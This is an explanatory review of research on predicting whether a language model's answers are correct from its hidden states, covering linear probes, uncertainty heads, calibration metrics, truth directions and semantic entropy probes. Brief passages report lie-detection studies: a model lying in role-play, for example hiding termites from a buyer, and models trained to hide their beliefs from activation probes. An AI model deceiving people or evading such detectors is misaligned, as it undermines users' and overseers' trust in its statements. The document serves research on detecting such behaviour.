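# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from its hidden states and trained uncertainty heads

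## What is predicted, and how a probe or head is built and scored

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Confidence estimation gives the probability that each answer is right, so that a person or program can decide whether to rely on it, check it or discard it. One approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on answers already marked right or wrong. The probe uses the model's hidden states, the vectors it computed while writing, to predict whether an answer is right. A related method attaches a trainable module, called an uncertainty head, to the model and often adjusts the model as well.

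Such classifiers usually beat chance, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the model's hidden states encode whether the answer is correct. Others think the classifier detects the model's uncertainty, that the ability to predict correctness has to be trained into the model, or that much of the score comes from clues in the question and the text.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The model answers Hartford and goes on to describe the city. A separate estimator then uses the model's computation to score how likely the answer is to be correct, say 0.93. If the model had answered New Haven, a good estimator would give a low score. Orgad and colleagues let the estimator use the model's internal states, but not search engines or other language models.

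The target can also be how often a model answers a question correctly. Models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same question may get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know".

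### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model cuts its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single letters (Preiß, 2025, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*). It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes into a token's vector some information from the tokens around it, or only from earlier tokens if the model writes text. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

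A 20-token answer from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, gives 560 hidden states to choose from, one per token at each of the model's 28 layers. Each is a list of 3,584 numbers.

### The recipe

Orgad and colleagues follow the common procedure on four models of seven or eight billion parameters and ten datasets. For most datasets they use 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing. Each model writes free-form answers, always choosing the most likely next token. They mark an answer correct if the reference answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. On one dataset, where this rule rejected good answers, they use a language model to mark them instead. They exclude refusals, store hidden states at chosen tokens, such as the last token of the answer, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state.

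Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and squeezes it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}\tilde{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the hidden state, usually after rescaling so that each coordinate has mean zero and unit variance over the training set. The vector $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, and $b$ is a constant. With labels $z_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise

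$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[z_i\log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part of the loss penalizes confident mistakes most. The second, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 3,584 weights and a thousand examples could fit the training labels perfectly by chance.

Researchers don't know in advance which layer to read, so they fit a separate probe on each one and keep the best. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, trains one logistic regression per layer and selects the layer with the best ranking score on a development set. This choice must not use the test questions, because with 28 layers, the best of the 28 noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the layers are equally good.

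The other precaution is to split the data by question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that earlier results on the same model were inflated because each source item produced several rows, and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. A probe can then score well by recognising the item. Splitting by question removes this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its questions into five folds and scores each fold with a probe trained on the other four.

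### What each variant trains

Training a linear probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model frozen. The probe adds almost no computation when the model runs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses linear probes on the grounds that they are too simple to learn the task themselves, so whatever they detect must already be in the hidden state.

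A small neural-network probe has one or more extra layers and can pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. The language model is still frozen. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes catch only shallow patterns and reports better detection with a neural network. More flexible probes need more labels, though. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) used a seven-billion-parameter model to compare a linear probe on the last token, which has 3,584 weights, with a larger one that reads all layers at every token and has 100,352. The small probe came close to its best score with fewer labels, and the large one overtook it only when labels were plentiful.

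An attached head adds an output to the model, alongside its word predictions, that gives a probability. If the model stays frozen, the head is a probe; it differs from one only when training also changes the model. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares three set-ups: a small network on frozen last-layer features, the same network with LoRA (small added matrices that change the model's intermediate features while the original weights stay fixed), and LoRA with the task rephrased as a multiple-choice question, which the model answers with a token for yes or no. The LoRA versions also penalise the model for drifting from its original predictions.

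Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Kadavath and colleagues did this for P(IK): they added a head, trained it together with the whole model, and read the result at the last token of the question. Fine-tuning takes much more compute than fitting a logistic regression on stored vectors. Even with LoRA, each of Kapoor and colleagues' runs took about one to three GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day). Fine-tuning can also score better. On long-form answers, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports ranking scores above 0.85 for linear probes and above 0.89 with LoRA.

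### Ranking and calibration

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of an estimator. In one of Kirin's tests, 94% of the model's usable answers to grade-school maths problems were right, so an estimator that called every answer right would be 94% accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

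Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The 0.9 and 0.7 are higher than both wrong answers' scores, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.2 but lower than 0.6. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Dividing all five scores by ten doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But the probe's highest score is now 0.09, for an answer that is right, and its average is about 0.06 on a set where 60% of answers are right. The scores are useless as probabilities because they are not calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 80% of the answers that get a score of 0.8 are right.

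Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting answers into $B$ bins by score:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average score. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. With only five answers, one bin must do: the original scores average 0.56 against 60% right, an error of 0.04, and the shrunken ones give 0.54. ECE has its own blind spot. A probe that outputs 0.6 for every answer has an error of zero here and cannot tell any answer from any other.

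The Brier score is sensitive to both failures. It is the mean squared gap between the score and the label, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2$, and lower is better. It is 0.17 for the five original scores, 0.24 for the constant 0.6 and 0.52 for the shrunken scores, compared with 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5.

Brier scores from different models are hard to compare, because a probe that always outputs the model's overall accuracy $r$ scores $r(1-r)$, which differs between models. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores for a correctness probe that improve from 0.157 on a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 on one with 14 billion. On a model that is right 86% of the time, a probe that always outputs 0.86 would score 0.12, so these scores can be interpreted only alongside each model's accuracy.

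Real estimators can differ widely in calibration even when they rank answers about equally well. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic, where it ranked questions very well (AUROC 0.928) but had a mediocre Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC on the same test a little, to 0.987, and lowered the Brier score to 0.042. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on drift cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

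Poor calibration is often easy to fix with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. $T$ is fitted on held-out labelled data, which needs to resemble the data the probe will run on. For an estimator that predicts right or wrong, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can improve calibration but not AUROC.

Random sampling also complicates scoring. If a model gets a question right two times in three, an estimator that reads only the question can do no better than output 2/3. Scored against single replies, this output still has an expected Brier score of 2/9, or about 0.22. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that, in general, the squared error against the model's long-run success rate equals the expected squared error against single replies minus the variance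 of correctness across replies. They recommend measuring error against the success rate when the goal is to decide how many attempts to give a question.

### Baselines that need no training

A probe is worth its labels only if it beats signals that are already there. The simplest is the probability the model gave to its own tokens. Orgad and colleagues take the mean, the minimum or the maximum over the answer, so that the mean, for an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a question $Q$, is

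$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid Q, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The probability a model gives its answer works best as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single token. In free text, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the model spreads probability over every phrasing of the same idea, so the sentence it wrote can have a low probability even when all the phrasings together have a high one.

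Sampling several answers to the same question avoids this problem. Kapoor and colleagues sampled ten, grouped them by meaning with a second model, and used the probability of the group closest to the original answer as the confidence in that answer. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings across such samples, builds on the same idea. Kapoor and colleagues' method requires ten generations, plus a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the sample size.

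The third baseline has the model judge its own answer. In the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues, the model is shown the question and its proposed answer, then asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence score is the probability it gives to (A), usually as a share of the total for (A) and (B). Without examples in the prompt, the scores were near 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty worked examples improved calibration, and showing the model five of its own samples helped further, mostly on short answers.

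On trivia questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.60 for the mean token score (computed from raw logits), 0.66 for P(True) and 0.71 for a probe on the last token of the answer. On a test of pronouns and gender stereotypes, the same methods scored 0.56, 0.45 and 0.82. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same dataset, while the baselines used none. On the base version of the same model, the last-token probe barely beat the minimum token probability on trivia, at 0.83 against 0.82. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which tested seven models of up to seven billion parameters, found that simple output-confidence scores beat probes on every model above 410 million parameters. A probe's AUROC quoted without these baselines is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states hold any extra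 information.

### Access to activations

The baselines need only a model's output, or at most its token probabilities. A probe needs the hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model through an API do not normally supply. Published work therefore mostly uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of these are small. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains correctness probes on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* uses models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

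*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) probed two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Its probes predict which of four options the model will finally choose, not whether that choice is correct. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, and predicting the choice required a probe that learns which tokens in the long reasoning text to weight. Anthropic has compared lie-detection methods, including truth probes, in five test settings, some of which use commercially deployed Claude models, but detecting a lie is a different task from detecting an honest mistake.

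The best evidence on how model size affects probes comes from Wu and Wei, who trained probes on 20 open models to separate true statements from false ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, the probe error, defined as one minus the AUROC, fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, or roughly 14% with each doubling of size. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest model needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best score, and the largest needed about 240. If the same holds for a model's own answers, results on seven-billion-parameter models understate what a probe could do on a current commercial system. It may not hold, because the false statements in that test are facts with one name swapped, whereas a model's own mistakes are statements it assigned enough probability to generate.

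## The view that hidden states record whether an answer is right

On this view, a language model's hidden states record whether a claim is true as the model reads or writes it, even when the text it produces is false. A probe only has to extract this information. Several early experiments used statements that researchers had prepared, often with one value swapped to make them false. Later experiments used answers the models generated, which is a harder and more useful test.

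### Statements from a table

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some notion of truth to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that people used to believe this. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the writer is more likely to go on to the other planets. A model can predict these continuations better if it can tell the true sentence from the false one.

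A model whose hidden states record whether an answer is right can still write falsehoods. It commits to one token at a time, so it may start with "Pluto is the smallest", which leaves few true ways to finish. That opening sounds plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but GPT-4 wrongly finished it with "dwarf planet". A single false phrasing can also be more likely than any one of the many true ones, and random sampling sometimes picks a bad word. In all these cases, the hidden states could record the mistake only after the model had made it.

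To test this, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five topics, they made true statements from a reference table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by using a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

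They ran each statement through OPT-6.7b or Llama 2 7B, two open models with 32 layers each, and recorded the hidden state at one of five layers. The classifier was a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They always tested it on a topic missing from its training data, so it could not score well by learning facts about that topic.

About half the statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The classifier averaged 71% on OPT at layer 20 and 83% on Llama 2 at layer 16, where it ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. OPT scored only 54% when asked directly, after three or five worked examples, whether the statements were true. The same classifier also scored 54% when it used hidden states from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the statements was little help in telling which were true. When Azaria and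 Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the classifier's accuracy on its own training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, which suggests that it was not just memorising.

The classifier's scores also differed from the probabilities OPT gave the sentences. OPT rated "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times as likely as "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the phrase is common. The classifier gave the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. Odd wording could still mislead the classifier, which gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" only 0.05.

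The results on OPT's own sentences were weaker. Three people checked 245 statements that OPT had written, and the best layer's classifier labelled 64% of them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.76. It labelled too many statements true, and choosing a higher threshold on 30% of them brought accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4, given only the text, agreed with the human labels on 84% of the statements. Both probed models are weak by 2026 standards, and Wu and Wei's results on model size suggest the same method would do better on a larger one.

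### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on statements with a "not" added, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A classifier that detects truth should classify these easily.

| Test statements | Training statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
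|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics, no negations | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | Other topics, no negations | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | Other topics, no negations | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | Other topics, no negations | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies | All topics, plus negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

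An accuracy of 37% on a two-way choice means that the classifier got most of the negated facts backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned some property that correlates with truth in the training data but diverges from it elsewhere. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe for any of these would have done very well on the original topics. More varied data would rule some of them out, but researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those tend to be widely believed and easy to look up.

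Burns and colleagues had proposed a way round the labels in 2022, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It takes pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term of the loss is smallest when the probe's two outputs add up to one, and the second when one of them is near zero. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers, an early hint that models might hold information they don't express. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy, and most of them had learned which sentence contained the "not".

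Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that the models do represent truth, but along two directions, and that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes them up. They approximate the hidden state of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average hidden state for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ flips with negation: among affirmative statements it points towards the true ones, and among negated statements towards the false ones.

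The formula shows how a probe can end up below chance. True and false affirmative statements differ along $t_G + t_P$, so suppose a probe trained on them learns that direction. Negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. The gap between the probe's scores for a true and a false negated statement is then

$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly did.

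Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. The direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, with or without the word "not". They found no sizeable third direction when they added statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German. They also found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which uses $t_G$ and a correction for negation, was 94% accurate on topics it had not seen. Plain logistic regression got 95% with the same training data, so on this test the gain came from including enough negated statements. That may be why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra data helped so little, since they added negations from only one topic and used hidden states from only the last few layers. Bürger and colleagues' method did better on lies that Llama 3 told in role-play,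 such as an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer, where it got 94% and logistic regression got 79%. That test had only 104 clear-cut replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand.

They also found that after they removed both truth directions from the hidden states, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model seems to have features that track truth within only one subject, and a probe trained on a narrow dataset can pick these up.

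Later tests have been less favorable to this view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Bürger worked on, tried eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers under the same character prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 open models with two billion to a trillion parameters. The detectors improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie. But activation probes performed much worse on models that Cooney had trained to hide beliefs that could be verified from their written reasoning. Lying differs from making an honest mistake, but these probes should have worked if a general truth signal were easy to read.

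### Choosing among a model's own answers

A probe that scores answers to many different questions can do well just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Orgad and colleagues ruled this out by comparing answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest on their correctness probe, which reads the tokens that state the answer. They compared this answer with the model's most likely answer, a random choice from the 30, and the most frequent answer.

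On Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe's choices were more accurate overall on all three tasks: trivia, pronouns and maths. To see where the gains came from, Orgad and colleagues sorted the trivia questions by how the model behaved across the 30 attempts. When it was mostly right, the probe added little. There were larger gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, in three other situations:

- the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once;
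- a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often;
- the model gave more than ten different answers.

The probe often gave its highest score to a right answer that the model rarely produced. Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can encode which answer is right and still write a wrong one, perhaps because training rewards likely text over true text. They offer the method as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend it as a way to fix errors.

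The size of these gains needs careful interpretation. If one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, choosing the most frequent answer is almost certain to fail, so the probe could hardly do worse on those questions. The improvement over each task as a whole doesn't have this problem.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from the hidden state of the model's most likely answer, which of these patterns a question would show. The probes identified questions with many different answers well (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90 across four models) and questions with one consistent wrong answer poorly (0.59 to 0.67). Scattered guesses are apparently much easier to detect than consistent mistakes, but the view requires hidden states to record both.

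### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition that researchers can measure. For a question $q$, they take every pair made of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. Given some way $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

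Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting score is much like an AUROC within a single question. Averaging it over all phrasings of the question gives $K$, the model's knowledge of the fact. The model has perfect knowledge of the fact when $K = 1$.

An external score may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while an internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

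"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. They are hard to guess and have one clear answer. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up, which happened for 64% of questions. An LLM judge labeled each answer correct or incorrect. The three external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model gives that the answer is correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden states.

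One of their examples, from Gemma, is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
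| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gives both right answers the highest scores, so by this definition Gemma knows the fact perfectly. But none of the six scores is above 0.5, so the probe would have classified both right answers as wrong if used as a detector with the usual threshold.

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score. This gap is relative, so if the best external score orders half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap means the probe orders 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mostly because P(True) worked well on Llama. In about 7% of questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability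 below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

The probe's training data makes this last result harder to dismiss. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing the model's most likely answer, as the correct example, with a wrong answer sampled at high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more common). A probe that had only learned to detect likely text would have ranked an answer the model never writes near the bottom.

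The practical gain was small. Picking the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for picking the answer with the highest probability. Picking a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have given 44.3%, so the probe often missed a correct answer among them. When the candidates always included the reference answer, the probe reached 32.0%.

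The experiment also tested only three external scores, although the definition compares the probe with every possible one. Unlike the probe, none of the three was trained on labelled answers. Researchers disagree about whether output probabilities already contain most of what a probe finds. The probe was trained and tested on the same four kinds of question, each question had only one phrasing, and no model had more than nine billion parameters.

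### From decodable to known

The argument connecting these experiments is roughly that a probe can predict which answers are right on questions it has never seen. A linear probe is too simple to work out who makes the Volvo B58, so the model must have put that information in the hidden state. On this view, the model knows the answer and fails to express it when it writes something else.

Each experiment rules out a simpler explanation. Testing on new topics rules out a probe that has memorised facts about one subject, and balanced negations rule out one that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood. Comparing answers to the same question means that the question's difficulty can't explain the result. Ruling out simpler explanations matters most for the claim that a model "knows" an answer. As Gekhman and colleagues point out, a model can confidently classify an answer as wrong without being able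 to identify the right one, so success at judging single answers may reflect only uncertainty. Ranking the right answer above a long list of plausible wrong ones is better evidence that the model knows the fact.

Even if a model's hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, it doesn't follow that the model knows whether it is right. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a stock forecaster who relies on an uncle whose predictions are always wrong. By reversing them, the forecaster gets accurate forecasts that depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them. A probe could do the same with a model's hidden states, since training fits the probe's weights to the labels regardless of how the model uses those states. For the same reason, a probe's output of 0.8 need not mean that the model is 80% confident.

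They borrow three conditions from Harding (2023) for a pattern of activity to count as representing truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

The experiments above mainly show that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right. They provide much less evidence about whether the model uses it. When Orgad and colleagues pick an answer with a probe, the researchers, not the model, use the information. Bürger and colleagues leave changing the truth directions while the model runs, and observing the effect on its output, to future work. Use is hardest to see in the most striking cases of hidden knowledge, because the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of the information does affect the model's output, though. Gemma's P(True) for "Volvo Buses"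 was 0.98, so the model could endorse an answer that it would almost never give.

Because a model can have false beliefs, labels based on the truth may not match what it believes. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, an accurate record of its beliefs would mark the misconception as true, and training on the truth penalises the probe for reading that record correctly. Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid the problem by training on questions the model gets right, where its beliefs probably match the truth.

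None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have any, since tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, and they treat the question as largely empirical. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, gives some evidence that models have something like beliefs. It cites a model trained on moves in the board game Othello that keeps an internal picture of the board, and it finds that larger models answer related questions about the same fact more consistently. Consistent answers suggest that a model has something like a belief, but they can't show that a particular probe detects it.

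## The view that probes should be trained on the model's uncertainty

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that correctness is a poor training target because it depends on an answer key outside the model. They instead train a probe on the model's uncertainty, measured by semantic entropy, which is the spread of meanings among several answers to the same question. The probe can still find errors, because a model that knows the capital of France will say Paris every time, while one that doesn't may say Naples, then Rome, then Berlin.

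Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. It detects wrong answers well, but the model must generate five to ten extra answers to every question, which takes five to ten times as much computation. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from a single pass avoids almost all of that extra computation.

Kossen and colleagues expected that entropy would be easier to read from hidden states than correctness, because entropy is a property of the model, while correctness labels are external and can be noisy. Training on entropy also needs no answer key, so it can use any suitable questions, including ones nobody has answered.

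### From ten answers to a label

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues have the model write its most likely answer, and they store a hidden state from that pass. They then sample ten more answers at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens.

Next they group the ten answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, but "Paris" and "a city in France" don't, because the second doesn't entail the first. A separate language model judges entailment. The procedure takes the answers one at a time, adding each to an existing cluster if it matches a member and otherwise starting a new one.

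If cluster $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N = 10$ answers, its share is $p_k = n_k/N$, and the semantic entropy of the question is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model gives Hartford as the capital of Connecticut six times, New Haven three times and Bridgeport once. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The formula ignores which cluster is right, so six New Havens and three Hartfords would also give 0.90.

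Kossen and colleagues then turn the entropies into two classes, high and low, so that they can train the probe in the same way as an accuracy probe. They choose the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}\left(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{low}}\right)^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma}\left(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{high}}\right)^2$$

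Here $\bar{H}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{high}}$ are the average entropies of the two classes. Suppose five questions have entropies 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90 and 1.61. A threshold between 0.33 and 0.90 gives a total squared deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.54 for one between 0.90 and 1.61 and 0.82 for one between 0 and 0.33. The first threshold gives the smallest total, so the Connecticut question counts as high entropy. Splitting the questions into two equal halves worked almost as well, so the exact threshold matters little.

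The last step is a logistic regression from the hidden state to the high or low label. It outputs the probability that the question has high entropy, which serves as the estimated risk of a wrong answer. Kossen and colleagues tried two token positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, just before the end-of-text marker. With a probe at the end of the question, a system could decline to answer before the model writes anything.

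### Scores on the training task and on new ones

Kossen and colleagues tested their probes on short answers (about 15 characters) from Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and on full-sentence answers (about 100 characters) from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. The questions came from the datasets TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, asked here without the passages), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google).

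The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of short answers, and did only slightly worse before the answer began. Entropy may be easier to predict on some datasets, such as BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues think the very high scores for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, even in early layers, come largely from recognising that type of question.

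Another experiment tested whether the probe follows entropy or some incidental feature of the wording. TriviaQA supplies a passage with each question that makes the answer easy to find. These passages are normally left out, but adding them raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, which had clustered around a 0.9 probability of high entropy, also fell, although its training data had contained no passages. A probe that only recognised hard questions from their wording would probably have kept its estimates high, since the questions hadn't changed.

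The two kinds of probe were about equally good at detecting wrong answers on the training task. The entropy probe's average AUROC ranged from 2.0 points below the accuracy probe's to 2.8 points above it, depending on the model and answer length (a point is 0.01). This is a good result for a probe trained without correctness labels.

To test transfer, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. Here the entropy probe was ahead for every model:

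| Model | Answers | Entropy probe's lead over accuracy probe on new tasks (AUROC points, ± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Long | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Long | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

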